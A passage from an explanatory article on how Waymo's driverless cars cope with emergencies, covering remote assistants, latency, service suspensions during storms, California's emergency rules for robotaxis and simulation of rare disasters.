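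Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, and they need a local driving licence but don't need an American one. The report calls this an unprecedented risk. An American licence would show that an assistant had once learned American traffic rules, but it is weak evidence of skill in an emergency, as it is for the instructors in L2D. Companies could test the assistants directly by showing them recorded scenes and checking their answers.

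Remote assistants can also be wrong. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board investigation cited in the report. Waymo had told Markey that its cars can reject a bad suggestion, but this car did not. A confirmation check therefore adds safety only when the assistant has information that the car lacks, or makes different mistakes from the car.

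The report also raises connection delays as a concern. Waymo gave an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those overseas. Even if an overseas assistant answers instantly, the round trip takes half a second, in which time a car crossing at 30 mph covers about 7 metres. An assistant can't help with a sudden hazard at that speed, and the car has to check again for traffic before it acts on any answer. At a dark junction, though, the network delay was trivial compared with the minutes some cars spent in the queue.

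Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road-safety regulator, wants federal rules to require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. Backup staff would shorten the queue, but they would need to be available within minutes and couldn't help a car that had lost its connection.

### Taking the cars off the road

The simplest response is to suspend the service, and Waymo has done this more readily since the blackout. Five days after the blackout, it paused its Bay Area service because of a flash-flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. On 23 November 2026, it paused service at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San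 Francisco storms* (2026). For floods, this is close to what a careful human driver would do.

Withdrawing cars works less well once the emergency has started. Waymo's own buildings lost power during the blackout, so it began calling cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m. Cars were still on the streets when it suspended service at 5:55 p.m., and the busiest two hours for complaints came afterwards. Withdrawal can also go wrong when an event is planned. After San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic, and some ran out of power and needed towing.

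When service is suspended, passengers also have to find another way to travel. This is a minor inconvenience in a rainstorm, but in an evacuation it could strand people who have given up their own cars. Smith and a colleague have called for emergency plans that account for many people depending on automated vehicles, lost communications and overloaded assistants.

### California's emergency rules

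California law now addresses some of these problems. AB 1777 covers how driverless cars and emergency crews interact, including electronic boundaries (geofences) that officials can set around an emergency to keep the cars out. According to Freedom Bunker, which reposts news articles, the DMV adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that let it restrict part of a company's operations and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. The freeway ban is one such partial restriction. According to TuttoTech, California will fine robotaxi companies whose cars obstruct emergency vehicles from 2028.

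A geofence helps only if the cars can follow it. On the evening of the blackout, the city messaged companies at 5:32 and again at 5:37 to avoid the Grant Avenue fire. At 5:53, a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get Waymo to remove the car blocking the street. Fines might persuade a company to hire more staff, but they wouldn't move a car that was waiting for an answer.

San Francisco has asked for rules that would require companies to prepare before an emergency. They would have to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, share data on stopped cars and rehearse the plans with emergency crews. Cummings and Koopman also want extra permit conditions for larger fleets. Linking the rules to fleet size makes sense because ten waiting cars are a nuisance, but several hundred can overwhelm the streets and the hotline.

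The CPUC has taken a narrower approach. When Waymo applied to expand in California, San Diego's transport agency objected, citing the blackout and the risk of cars blocking its trams. The commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, then approved the expansion in August 2026. Their *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope and left questions about safe driving on public roads to the DMV. The staff reviewed a passenger safety plan, which does not have to show that the cars would keep clear of fire engines.

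### Simulated disasters

Companies can also simulate emergencies that their cars haven't met. In 2026, Waymo presented a world model that generates artificial sensor recordings of scenes such as tornadoes and flooded streets. Engineers no longer have to drive millions of miles to record a single example of a rare event. They can also repeat the same flood with deeper water, worse light or a truck close behind.

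Engineers who generate a flood in simulation still have to decide what the car should do in it. Suppose the car reaches deep water with traffic queuing behind it. It could wait, reverse towards the queue or turn across a solid line onto the wrong side of the road. Engineers have to choose which of these to demonstrate or reward, and how much risk to a stranger is acceptable to protect the passenger. If they reward the car only for staying dry, it will learn to stop and block the road. They also have to decide how the simulated drivers around it behave, because there is little data on how a street of frightened people would respond to a robotaxi turning round.

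To find the cause of the December jam in advance, Waymo would have had to simulate hundreds of cars together with the assistants answering them, the hotline and the failing phone network. A simulation with one car and one dead traffic light would probably have gone well, as thousands of real crossings did. Better pictures of dark junctions would not have prevented the jam either. The rehearsals that San Francisco proposes could cover the assistants, the hotline and the phone network. They would also let firefighters and dispatchers, who have more experience of emergencies than most of the drivers in a training set, weigh in on the disputed choices.
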